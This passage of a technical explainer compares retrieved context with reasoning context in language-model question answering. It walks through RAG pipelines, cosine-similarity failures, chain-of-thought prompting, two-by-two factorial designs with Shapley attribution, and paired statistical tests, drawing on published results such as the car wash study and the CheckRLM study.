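# Retrieved Context versus Reasoning Context in Language Model Question Answering

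## What counts as retrieved context and as reasoning context

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a short word or part of a word) at a time. Each new token depends on the model's parameters, which are fixed after training, and on the context, which is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far. People who cannot retrain a model can therefore try to improve its answers by changing the context. Retrieval-style context is text added because it resembles the question or bears on its subject, such as an encyclopedia passage or a similar question with its answer. Reasoning-style context is text added to set out or prompt steps towards an answer, such as a worked solution or an instruction to think step by step. Either can raise accuracy, and many systems use both, so a higher score alone is not enough to tell which one produced it.

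### One question in five prompts

Take the question "In which country does the publisher of the video game Assassin's Creed Unity have its head office?" It has two steps: the publisher is Ubisoft, and Ubisoft has its head office in France. Someone could put it to a model in any of these forms.

| Prompt | What the model receives |
| --- | --- |
| Question alone | In which country does the publisher of Assassin's Creed Unity have its head office? |
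| With a relevant passage | Assassin's Creed Unity is a 2014 action game. Ubisoft published it, and the company's Montreal studio led development. *Then the question.* |
| With an instruction to reason | *The question, then:* Work through the steps before you answer. |
| With both | *The passage, the question, then the instruction.* |
| With a similar solved question | In which country does the publisher of Assassin's Creed Syndicate have its head office? Ubisoft published Assassin's Creed Syndicate. Ubisoft has its head office in France. The answer is France. *Then the question.* |

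Given only the question, a model has to draw both facts from parametric knowledge, which is what it can recall from training without supporting text. The passage supplies the first fact, but the model still has to recall the second. The passage also mentions Montreal, which could lead a careless model to answer "Canada". The instruction to reason adds no facts about games or companies, but it can still help because a model that first writes "Ubisoft" has that word in its context when it names the country. In the combined prompt, the passage provides the company's name and the instruction prompts the model to connect it to a country.

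The solved question is harder to classify. A solved example placed before the real question is a demonstration, and the steps between its question and its answer are its rationale. This rationale shows how to find the publisher and then the country. It also contains the second fact that the real question needs, and it hints at the first, since games in one series usually share a publisher. It even contains the final answer, which a model could copy without following any step. An example about Super Mario Odyssey, whose publisher Nintendo has its head office in Japan, would show the same method without the useful facts.

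The two categories overlap because retrieval-style context is defined by why a text is included, and reasoning-style context by what the text contains. A rationale chosen for its similarity to the question fits both definitions, so an experiment that adds one tests both kinds of context at once unless it has controls that separate their effects.

### From a document collection to a prompt

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) automates the step of adding a passage to the prompt. A program searches a collection for text related to the question and gives that text to the model before it answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) introduced the name. In that paper, Lewis, Perez and colleagues split a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and used a neural network to turn each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the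 text's content. A second network embedded the question. The system ranked chunks by how well their embeddings matched the question's, joined the question to each of the top few chunks separately, and weighted the resulting answer probabilities by the chunks' retrieval scores. They also trained the question-embedding network and the answering model together, a step that many later systems skip.

*Adaptive Chunking* (de Moura Júnior, Lelong and Blangero, 2026) describes a more recent pipeline, built at the consultancy Ekimetrics, that has the same stages but more steps in the middle. After the initial splitting, post-processing breaks up chunks longer than 1,100 tokens, because one embedding would represent too many ideas, and merges chunks shorter than 100 tokens, which carry too little context to be useful. An embedding model encodes the question for comparison with the chunk embeddings.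 In the first of two ranking steps, a keyword search and an embedding search each propose 50 chunks. After duplicates are removed, a separate reranking model keeps the best ten. Those ten go into the prompt of the answering model, GPT-4.1, with an instruction to say that it does not know the answer if the chunks are insufficient.

That last instruction is common. The template in *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also instructs the model to answer from the context and to say that the answer cannot be determined if the context is insufficient. So a RAG prompt may add instructions as well as passages to the bare question, and a model may decline a question under RAG that it would have answered correctly from memory.

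### Similar is not the same as useful

The usual measure of match between two embeddings is cosine similarity. For a question vector $q$ and a chunk vector $d$,

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}=\frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

The numerator multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the products. The denominator divides out the lengths of the vectors, so the result depends only on the angle between them. It lies between −1 and 1, although for text embeddings it mostly falls between 0 and 1, according to *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025). Lewis and colleagues ranked by the numerator alone, the inner product, which gives the same value as the full formula when every vector has length one.

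Suppose that embeddings had only three coordinates: one for the game, one for publishing and one for everything else. The question "Who published Assassin's Creed Unity?" might become (3, 1, 0). Passage A repeats the game's title and adds that its reviews were mixed, so it becomes (3, 0, 1). Passage B contains the sentence that identifies Ubisoft as the publisher, surrounded by sentences about an unrelated town, and becomes (1, 1, 2). Then

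$$\cos(q,A)=\frac{9}{\sqrt{10}\sqrt{10}}=0.90 \qquad \cos(q,B)=\frac{4}{\sqrt{10}\sqrt{6}}\approx 0.52$$

Passage A wins easily and does not contain the answer.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, none with such a clear meaning, but real search models can fail in the same way. The passages are modeled on a pair from *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025), which tested embedding-based search. Across 250 questions, even the best search models preferred the passage with the answer less than 10% of the time. When a language model received the preferred passages, its performance was 34% lower than with no documents. These are worst-case results, because the misleading passages combined several features that raise similarity scores, including brevity and repeated names, and ordinary collections will rarely contain such text.

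Near-duplicates are a more ordinary hazard. *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about late deliveries in the third quarter of 2023, where the table for that quarter scored 0.88 and a table for the wrong period scored 0.89. Across the paper's 209 questions, the strongest embedding model ranked a table from the right family first 67.0% of the time, but ranked the one table that could answer the question first only 18.2% of the time. The answering model's F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 1, was 0.755 with the right table, 0.014 with no table and at best 0.330 with the top five retrieved tables. The researchers had created the look-alike tables on purpose, but the gap was, if anything, wider on a smaller set of naturally occurring tables, where one embedding model found the right family 94.8%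 of the time and the right table 14.3% of the time.

Cosine similarity itself may be part of the problem. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) proved that for some simple linear models, the cosine values depend on incidental training choices and can be arbitrary. They expect related problems in deep networks, but their proofs do not cover them.

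What a person running RAG wants is usefulness, and Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, define it without any reference to similarity. The utility of a passage $d$ for a model $L$ on a question $q$ is

$$u(d;L,q)=\mathrm{Acc}(L(q,d))-\mathrm{Acc}(L(q,\varnothing))$$

that is, accuracy with the passage minus accuracy without it. For the difference to be positive, the model must lack the knowledge, the passage must bear on the question, and the model must be able to make use of it. A passage that identifies Ubisoft as the publisher therefore has no utility for a model that can already recall this. The definition also scores one passage at a time, a limitation that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. A two-step question may need two passages, and each of them could have zero utility until the other is present.

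### Demonstrations, chains of thought and reasoning models

A standard demonstration is a question followed by its answer, with no reasoning. It shows the model the kind of task and the format to use. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added the steps between question and answer. In one demonstration, a man has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The standard version gives only the answer, 11, while the worked version first shows that two cans hold six balls and that five plus six is 11. In the paper's illustration, the test question is about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys six more. The model answered 27 after the standard demonstration, but after the worked one it wrote out its own steps and reached the correct answer, 9. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes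 before its final answer.

Wei and colleagues wrote eight such demonstrations by hand and used the same eight for four of their five arithmetic benchmarks. They didn't match the demonstrations to particular test questions, so the demonstrations come close to pure reasoning-style context. But they are still arithmetic problems placed before other arithmetic problems, so the distinction between retrieved and reasoning context is a matter of degree.

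Developers have since trained reasoning models to produce a long chain of thought before answering, even when the prompt doesn't ask for one. The full chain is called the reasoning trace. Some models let users turn reasoning on or off, and *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) uses this switch to compare answers from the same parameters in both modes. When reasoning is on, giving the model the question alone is nearly the same condition as adding an instruction to reason, because the model produces steps either way. A "question only" baseline from 2026 can therefore include reasoning, unlike a "no reasoning" baseline from 2022.

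What reasoning text can add also depends on who wrote it. If the prompt's author wrote it, as Wei and colleagues did, it can contain anything the author knows. It can also come from another model. In *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks*, Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected the traces that one model, the "thinker", produced on tens of thousands of problems, then searched them for traces to show a different model, the "solver". This is ordinary RAG in which the retrieved text is reasoning. A thinker's trace may contain facts or techniques that the solver could not have produced, so a gain from it is ambiguous in the same way as a gain from the Assassin's Creed Syndicate example. If the answering model writes its own trace, the trace adds nothing from outside the prompt and the model's parameters, but it can state a fact that the model would otherwise have failed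 to use, or a false one.

### Retrieval from a collection and recall from parameters

The word "retrieval" has a second meaning in this literature. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, use it for a model's direct recall of an answer from internal memory. They interfere with this memory by training a model to associate a question with a wrong answer, and their main experiments involve no search and no passages. Gekhman and colleagues use "generative self-retrieval" for a model's recall of related facts in its trace before answering. Neither paper is evidence about RAG. It is clearer to use "retrieval" for searching an external collection and "recall" for drawing on the model's parameters. Lewis and colleagues (2020) made the same distinction between non-parametric and parametric memory. An operator can inspect and replace the contents of non-parametric memory much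 more easily than those of parametric memory.

One answer can draw on both. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the RAG system of Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. A correct answer from a RAG system therefore does not prove that the passages supplied it.

Recall can also fail in two ways. A model may never have stored a fact, or it may have stored the fact but be unable to produce it on request. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the two. It tests storage by giving models the text that precedes a fact in Wikipedia and having them complete the statement or answer a question about it. It tests knowledge by asking about the same fact in several wordings and in both directions. On 2,150 facts, the strongest models had stored 95–98% but failed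 to recall 25–33% without reasoning. A retrieved passage can repair either kind of failure, while reasoning can repair some failures of the second kind. For a stored fact, retrieved context and reasoning context may therefore be substitutes, and an improvement from one does not show that the other would not have helped.

### The benchmarks

Six sets of questions recur in experiments on the two kinds of context.

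- MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing examinations.
- HotpotQA has about 113,000 questions based on Wikipedia, which Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, designed to require more than one document.
- MuSiQue has about 25,000 questions of two to four steps, which Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, composed from single-step ones; *ConRAG* (2026) gives the example "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?"
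- SimpleQA asks short factual questions, and 903 of the 1,000 in its corrected version, SimpleQA-Verified, need only one step.
- GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.
- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

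## How an experiment separates the two effects

Suppose a model answers 50% of a set of questions correctly on its own, and 78% when given both retrieved passages and an instruction to reason. The 28-point gain could come from either addition or from both. To separate their effects, an experimenter also has to measure accuracy with retrieval alone and with reasoning alone, using the same model, questions and settings.

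### The two-by-two design

Let $A_{00}$ be the accuracy with neither component, $A_{10}$ with retrieval only, $A_{01}$ with reasoning only and $A_{11}$ with both. This is a two-by-two design, the smallest kind of factorial experiment, meaning one that tests every combination of its components. The separate effect of each component is its gain over the bare question:

$$E_{\text{ret}}=A_{10}-A_{00}\qquad E_{\text{reas}}=A_{01}-A_{00}$$

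The interaction is the part of the joint gain that these two effects leave unexplained:

$$I=(A_{11}-A_{00})-E_{\text{ret}}-E_{\text{reas}}=A_{11}-A_{10}-A_{01}+A_{00}$$

Here is an invented example.

| | No reasoning | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No retrieval | 50% | 60% |
| Retrieval | 62% | 78% |

Retrieval alone adds 12 points and reasoning alone adds 10. If the effects were additive, the two together would reach 72%. They reach 78%, so the interaction is +6 points. Two-step questions could produce this pattern if the passages supply a fact that the model can use only by working through another step. A negative interaction would suggest that retrieval and reasoning correct some of the same errors, for example when either a passage or a chain of thought can help the model recall a fact it has stored.

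Many papers instead run a stepwise comparison, adding one component at a time and crediting each with the rise in score that follows. This method credits the whole interaction to the component added second, so the order can change which component looks more important. In the invented example, adding retrieval first raises the score by 12 points and adding reasoning then raises it by another 16, so reasoning looks more important. If reasoning is added first, it is credited with 10 points and retrieval with 18, so retrieval looks more important.

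One remedy is to average each component's contribution over both orders. This average is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members:

$$\phi_{\text{ret}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(A_{10}-A_{00})+(A_{11}-A_{01})\big]=E_{\text{ret}}+\tfrac{I}{2}$$

The formula for reasoning is the same with the roles exchanged. Retrieval gets (12 + 18) / 2 = 15 points and reasoning gets (10 + 16) / 2 = 13, which add up to the full 28. Each component receives half of the interaction, so their shares always differ by the same amount as their separate effects, here 2 points.

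The averages also don't show the interaction. If the single-component accuracies had been 65% and 63%, with accuracy still at 50% with neither component and 78% with both, the average contributions would again be 15 and 13 points, but the interaction would be zero. Readers may need to know the interaction, so it is worth reporting all four accuracies.

Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, ran an experiment with this design, though on text classification rather than question answering. They took instructions that economists had written for human annotators and gave four models either the full text or one-line category descriptions. They tested each version with and without reasoning, using the same items throughout. Reasoning made up for at most part of the missing content, and it added little or nothing when the models had the full instructions. This suggests a zero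 or negative interaction. The researchers supplied the content by hand, so the experiment involved no search.

Each further component doubles the number of conditions, so four components have 16 combinations, and they can be added in 24 different orders. Chong (2026), in *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization*, tested all 16 combinations of four RAG features on 24 questions with two models, and had another model score the answers from 1 to 5. One feature checks whether a draft answer covers every part of the question, and searches again if it does not. It added 0.51 points when the system did not use tables of contents to find relevant sections, but only 0.27 when it did. The formula above gives an interaction of −0.24. Chong reports −0.12 because the usual factorial convention halves the figure, so interactions from different papers may not be directly comparable.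 Chong treats this interaction as only suggestive. It was the only one of eleven whose 95% interval excluded zero, and it shrank when other models did the scoring.

If researchers skip some combinations, the order problem can return in the analysis. Type I sums of squares, a standard way to divide up variation in scores, assign variation to factors in the order the analyst enters them, while Type III sums adjust each factor for all the others. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) covers 167 RAG configurations, spread unevenly over the possible combinations. It scans 28 interactions with Type I sums, then checks the most important one with Type III sums and finds that it remains significant.

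### A stepwise comparison: the car wash problem

A user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but many models have recommended walking. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 this question 20 times with each of six prompts.

| Prompt | Correct answers |
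| --- | --- |
| Question alone | 0 of 20 (0%) |
| Role as an expert advisor | 0 of 20 (0%) |
| Role and user profile | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Role and reasoning framework | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Role, framework and profile | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Role, framework, profile and RAG text | 20 of 20 (100%) |

The reasoning framework, STAR, instructs the model to set out the situation, task, action and result in turn. The profile describes the user, their Honda Civic and the driveway where it is parked. Jo's interview-coaching product looks up such profiles in a database, but in the experiment Jo inserted the profile directly and simulated the RAG text. The study therefore tests the effect of having relevant facts in the prompt, not how well a search would find them.

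Jo credits the framework with 85 points, the profile with 10 and the RAG text with 5, based on adding them in that order. Four of the six prompts, all with the role, also show the effects of adding the profile before the framework. Accuracy was 0% with neither, 30% with only the profile, 85% with only the framework and 95% with both. The profile therefore adds 30 points before the framework and 10 after it, while the framework adds 85 points first and 65 second. Averaging the two orders gives the framework 75 points and the profile 20, which is twice Jo's figure for the profile but leaves the ranking the same. The RAG text's effect can't be averaged this way because Jo never tested it alone or with only one of the other two components. [Medprompt](#), a prompting method for medical questions, has a similar stepwise breakdown.

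The interaction here is −20 points, mostly because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. The separate effects add up to 115%, so the interaction had to be −15 or lower however the components worked. Yet the profile removed a larger share of failures when added to the framework (2 of 3) than on its own (6 of 20). When one component already brings accuracy close to 100%, the points a second one adds are a poor measure of its usefulness.

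A difference of two trials is also very little evidence. Each prompt had 20 trials, so each trial is worth 5 points, and the RAG text added only one correct answer. Jo used Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. The test gives p = 0.001 for the framework against the profile (17 correct answers against 6), p ≈ 0.60 for the step from 17 to 19, and p = 1 for the step from 19 to 20. Jo also ran the prompt with both framework and profile about six days after the others, so a change in the service could have affected the last two comparisons.

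The large effect of the framework did not carry over to a longer prompt. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo found that the short prompt with the framework scored 100 out of 100 on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. Inside the product's prompt of more than 60 lines, the same framework scored 0 of 20 with one profile and 6 of 20 with another. Jo suspects that instructions such as "Lead with specifics" push the model to a conclusion before it reasons. In one test the model opened by recommending walking, worked through the four steps, and ended by recommending driving. This explanation remains a hypothesis because the two prompts differ in many other ways. Jo now says the 85, 10 and 5 points apply only to simple prompts.

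### Crossing similar examples with rationales

Demonstrations need a different two-by-two design because a similar worked example is both retrieval-style and reasoning-style context. The design varies whether the examples are chosen for their similarity to the question or at random, and whether they include rationales.

| | Answers only | Answers with rationales |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random examples | Task and format | Adds worked steps |
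| Similar examples | Adds similarity | Adds both |

The formulas are the same as before, with random examples without rationales as the baseline. A positive interaction now means that rationales help more when the examples are similar. This could happen because similar problems share a method, or because their rationales contain facts that the test question needs, as in the Assassin's Creed Syndicate example. Adding examples with the same steps but different facts, like the one about Nintendo, would help distinguish these explanations.

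*Dr.ICL* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compared similar with random examples on five datasets. It included rationales only on the three datasets that call for multi-step reasoning or arithmetic, so the effect of rationales cannot be separated from the effect of the task. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the most similar examples, the least similar ones and an unretrieved set. It ranked examples by their questions alone, so the wording of a rationale could not influence the choice, but on reasoning tasks it kept the rationales throughout. It also switched the models' thinking mode on and off with 128 worked examples in the prompt, which changes the steps that the model writes but not the steps that it reads. Neither experiment tests retrieved and unretrieved examples both with and without rationales on the same task.

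Rationales also make a prompt much longer. Chung and colleagues note that one worked geometry example can be about 30 times as long as an example from BANKING77, a set of customer-service queries to classify. Results can also vary with which examples are randomly chosen, so *Enhancing Reasoning with Collaboration and Memory* (2025) reports averages over six runs of each condition. The order of the examples can matter too. When Chung and colleagues shuffled the same examples five times, accuracy on reasoning tasks varied more between orderings as the number of examples grew.

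### Conditions without reasoning

Both designs need a condition in which the model does not reason, and this condition can be hard to create. A model can still write out steps in its visible answer when its thinking mode is off, and worked examples encourage this. Other settings can change the condition by accident. In the car wash follow-up, Jo notes that setting the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, also disabled Sonnet 4.6's extended thinking.

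In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) measured how much extra reasoning a model can do while answering. They collected chains of thought from three models, then altered or removed each chain and asked the model that had written it for an answer. In free generation, the model could write anything before answering. In the forced condition, the researchers began the answer with "Thus, the answer is", so the model had to complete it immediately. They call the forced condition "retrieval mode", although it involves no search. The accuracies on AIME 2025 were as follows.

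| Model | Chain supplied, free | Chain supplied, forced | No chain, free | No chain, forced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 78.00% | 78.00% | 28.33% | 0.00% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.33% | 91.33% | 7.00% | 4.00% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-671B | 88.00% | 88.67% | 46.33% | 0.00% |

When the chain is supplied, the models score about the same whether they write freely or have to answer at once. Without it, OLMo and DeepSeek can still solve many problems if they write freely, evidently by reasoning afresh. Supplying the chain therefore raises DeepSeek's score by about 42 points in free generation and 89 when it has to answer at once. The first gain comes from giving a chain to a model that can also reason for itself, while the second is measured against having no written steps at all. A paper that labels free generation without a supplied chain "no reasoning" will report the first kind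 of gain as if it were the second. For GPT-OSS, the two gains differ by only 3 points.

A model forced to answer without a chain of thought can still use what it already knows. Under this condition, the three models scored 36%, 44% and 47% on GPQA-Diamond, where random guessing among four options would score 25%. Answering correctly this way is much harder on AIME, where a guess has to match one whole number out of a thousand.

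### Controls for the content of the added text

Even a complete two-by-two design shows only that adding a certain text changed accuracy. Further conditions help identify which features of the text mattered.

| Control | Explanation that it tests |
| --- | --- |
| Random passages | Any passages would have the same effect |
| Meaningless text of equal length | The extra length causes the change |
| Traces from unrelated problems | The model picks up a format or a habit of writing steps |
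| Gold evidence | Poor search hides the value of good passages |
| Text with the answer removed | The model copies the answer |
| Only questions that the model fails alone | The model already knew the answer |

Meaningless text can lower accuracy by itself, so it is not a neutral baseline. Chen and colleagues replaced each word of a reasoning chain with a word drawn at random from the chain's own vocabulary, which keeps the number of words but destroys the content. On GPQA-Diamond, OLMo's forced accuracy was 58% with the real chain, 36% with no chain and 22% with random words. The chain's advantage is thus 22 points over no chain and 36 over random words. Reporting only the random-word baseline can make a chain look more useful than it is, so it is better to report both.

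Unrelated worked examples can help for reasons that have little to do with their content. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), commonsense examples with rationales substantially improved accuracy on arithmetic questions that shared their multiple-choice format, but helped much less on arithmetic questions with another type of answer. In the same paper, instructions that encouraged reasoning improved accuracy, while irrelevant and misleading instructions, included as controls, did not. Researchers can run similar controls on traces and evidence together, for instance by pairing a trace with a passage that contradicts it.

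Gold evidence helps locate the cause of a failure. If accuracy is low with retrieved passages but high with gold ones, the problem is in the search. If accuracy stays low with gold evidence, the model may be unable to combine the facts, or the annotators may have missed something. The benchmark DeR2 extends this comparison to four versions of the input.

To check for copied answers, Luo and colleagues counted how often a retrieved example had the same answer as the test question. On four of their datasets, the rate was close to chance. On Natural Questions, it was up to 12%, compared with a chance rate of about zero. In most of the 100 matching cases they inspected, the retrieved question meant the same as the test question. Some of the gain from retrieving similar examples on that dataset could therefore come from copying the answer.

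Leaks are harder to remove from a rationale. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) describes a test that deletes sentences such as "therefore the answer is C" before showing the rationale to a model. Accuracy changed little or not at all. Chen and colleagues masked every occurrence of the correct answer in GPT-OSS's AIME chains, and accuracy fell from 91.3% to 73.3%. The tasks differ, but masking also removes more, since an answer can appear in a rationale without a sentence that declares it. Even after masking, the answer may be easy to work out. One of the AIME chains ends by adding 21 and 49 to get 70, and with every 70 masked, the model only has to repeat the addition.

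*Long Context vs. RAG for LLMs* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) filtered out questions that the model could already answer. GPT-4o answered questions from a range of datasets without any context, and only those it got wrong were kept. This makes it more likely that a later correct answer depends on the supplied text. But the scoring required an exact match, so the filter could also keep questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly in different words. A model may also fail a question on one attempt and pass it on the next, in which case some of the improvement would have happened without any added text. In a two-by-two design, the filter also sets $A_{00}$ to nearly zero, and the selected questions may respond to retrieval and reasoning differently from the full set. An experiment can instead keep all the questions and report results separately for those that the model got right and wrong without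 context.

### Paired tests and bootstrap intervals

When two prompts face the same questions, the informative cases are those on which only one of them succeeds. McNemar's test uses these alone. If $b$ questions are correct only with the first prompt and $c$ only with the second, then

$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and a value above 3.84 corresponds to p < 0.05. Suppose that two prompts get 124 and 134 of 200 questions right. If they disagree on 14 questions, 2 in favor of the first prompt and 12 in favor of the second, the statistic is 7.1. If they disagree on 70, split 30 to 40, it is 1.4. The accuracies are identical in both cases, but only the first gives good evidence of a difference. When the disagreements are few, an exact version of the test is safer.

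*A Multimodal Manufacturing Safety Chatbot* (2025) reports that systems that retrieved three chunks were correct 67% of the time and systems that retrieved seven were correct 68% of the time, over 720 pairs of answers (p = 0.445). The paper gives the test statistic as χ² = 38, which does not fit that p-value. The 38 is probably the number of pairs in which only the three-chunk system was correct. If only the seven-chunk system was correct in another 46 pairs, that would produce both the p-value and the one-point gap.

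A non-significant result can also come from a small test or a weak version of the component. *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models in Answering Pediatric Critical Care* (Chanci, Moore and colleagues, 2025) crossed RAG with two prompt styles on 92 medical questions. The largest model's accuracy ranged from 74% to 79%, a difference of five questions, and neither RAG nor chain of thought made a significant difference for any model. But the RAG system supplied only three 200-character chunks. The alternative to chain of thought still asked for a brief explanation, so the experiment cannot measure the full effect of reasoning.

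A bootstrap can provide a confidence interval for the interaction, which involves four conditions rather than the two that McNemar's test compares. The analyst draws questions at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original. Each drawn question keeps its results from all four conditions. The analyst then recalculates the interaction and repeats the procedure thousands of times. The middle 95% of the resulting values form the interval. *Three Sides of Retrieval* (2026), a study of three RAG features, uses 10,000 repetitions for its effect sizes.

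Interactions need large test sets, because the errors of all four accuracies add up. In the invented example with 200 questions, and treating the four sets of answers as independent, the standard error of the interaction is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.50\cdot0.50+0.62\cdot0.38+0.60\cdot0.40+0.78\cdot0.22}{200}}\approx 0.067$$

or 6.7 points. The 95% interval around the interaction of +6 would run from about −7 to +19. It would take roughly 960 questions for the interval to exclude zero. Using the same questions in every condition often reduces the error, but a test set of 100 or 200 questions will usually be too small to establish an interaction of this size.

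Collecting more answers to the same question doesn't replace testing more questions. Chen and colleagues sampled ten chains for each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, 300 in total. Their stated standard error of at most 2.9 points is calculated as if the 300 results were independent, so it understates the uncertainty about how the models would do on other problems. To generalize to other problems, an analyst should resample the 30 problems and keep each problem's ten chains together. The car wash study has only one question to resample, so no interval calculated from its 120 trials can apply to other questions.

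## Supplying facts the model lacks

A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens about a question and still lack a fact that the answer depends on. Its trace draws only on the prompt and the parameters, so if neither carries information about the fact, a longer trace cannot supply it. Let $F$ be the missing fact, $q$ the prompt and $\theta$ the parameters. Whatever the model writes before it answers,

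$$P(\text{answer}=F)\le\max_f P(F=f\mid q,\theta)$$

The right-hand side is the success rate of the best possible guess from the prompt and the parameters. Reasoning can bring a model up to this limit, for instance by ruling out options in a multiple-choice question, but only new information can raise the limit. The statement of a competition mathematics problem determines its answer, so the limit is 100% and reasoning can be enough.

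A model cannot work out an unknown birth date by estimating the person's age. In *CheckRLM*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked QwQ-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, for the birth date of the director of the film *Slap Her... She's French*. Melanie Mayron, who directed the 2002 film, was born on October 20, 1952. QwQ instead named Jim Abrahams as the director, dated the film to 1975, assumed that he was in his mid-thirties at the time, and answered February 25, 1940. The arithmetic is fine, but the director and the year are both wrong. Even if the model had known both, assuming that the director was between 30 and 50 would have left about 7,300 possible dates.

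The researchers also gave QwQ three retrieved passages, two of which identified Mayron as the director. For the first step, QwQ only had to find the name in its prompt instead of recalling it. None of the passages contained Mayron's date of birth, so the second step still required recall, and QwQ answered "Unknown". QwQ may have stored the date but been unable to recall it.

The effect of a search therefore depends on both the search and the model. Let $h$ be the share of questions for which the search returns all the evidence that the answer needs, $u$ the average rise in accuracy on those questions, and $d$ the average fall on the others. Then

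$$\text{gain}=h\,u-(1-h)\,d$$

With $h$ = 0.4, $u$ = 50 points and $d$ = 5 points, the gain is 20 − 3 = 17 points. A model that already knows most of the answers has a small $u$. Accuracy can fall on the other questions if the passages mislead the model or cause it to decline to answer. If incomplete evidence still helps, $d$ is negative.

### One retrieval step for a reasoning model

Xu and colleagues compared QwQ with and without retrieval on HotpotQA, MuSiQue, SimpleQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and IIRC. Questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA require facts from several linked Wikipedia pages, and those in IIRC are about an article that contains only part of the necessary information. Both prompts include an instruction to reason step by step. The retrieval prompt adds the three best-matching passages and an instruction to answer from them. In the two-by-two design, this comparison of $A_{01}$ with $A_{11}$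 measures what retrieval adds for a model that already reasons, but it cannot show the interaction between retrieval and reasoning.

The paper reports exact match, which gives credit only for an answer identical to the reference, and the overlap score F1. If $P$ is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, and $R$ the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer, then

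$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For the reference "October 20, 1952", the answer "October 1952" has $P$ = 1 and $R$ = 2/3, which gives an F1 of 0.8 and an exact match of 0. The answer "October 20, 1962" is wrong but still has an F1 of 0.67. The table shows F1 multiplied by 100. Its last row is the paper's overall average of the F1 and exact-match scores from all five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Reasoning alone | One retrieval step | ReAct | Search-o1 | CheckRLM |
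| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA | 10.5 | 31.4 | 30.1 | 35.4 | 40.0 |
| HotpotQA | 38.4 | 52.7 | 48.2 | 62.0 | 66.3 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 34.6 | 46.4 | 45.9 | 71.4 | 73.4 |
| IIRC | 24.8 | 25.0 | 21.9 | 29.2 | 33.1 |
| MuSiQue | 18.5 | 19.3 | 22.3 | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| Overall average | 21.8 | 31.6 | 28.4 | 41.5 | 45.4 |

One retrieval step raised the overall average by about 10 points, with similar gains in F1 (9.6) and exact match (10.0). The gain was largest on SimpleQA, where a question usually depends on a single obscure fact. Exact matches there rose from 4.6% to 24.2% of the 500 sampled questions. Qwen3-8B, which is much smaller than QwQ, averaged 17.7 without retrieval and 26.8 with three retrieved passages, outscoring QwQ without retrieval.

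On MuSiQue, F1 rose by only 0.8 points and exact match by 2.6, most likely because the evidence for one step can be hard to find before the previous step has an answer. One question, for example, asks about the currency used where Billy Giles died. A search can match his name, but the passage about the currency may not mention him. HotpotQA questions also need more than one document, yet F1 rose by 14.3 points there. Xu and colleagues say that a model cannot answer MuSiQue questions from isolated clues, which may explain the difference.

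Search-o1's result supports this explanation. Search-o1 lets the same model search repeatedly while it reasons, and it reached 33.3 on MuSiQue, so the collection contained useful evidence that the single search had missed. But each further search adds more passages as well as using a better-informed query. The paper doesn't test a single search that returns as many passages as Search-o1 collects in total, so the improvement could come from the extra passages, the better queries, or both.

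Refusals may also have cancelled some of the benefit, because "unknown" scores zero even where a guess from memory might have earned points. On IIRC, retrieval left QwQ's F1 almost unchanged and lowered Qwen3-8B's from 21.0 to 19.8.

### Questions written from recent papers

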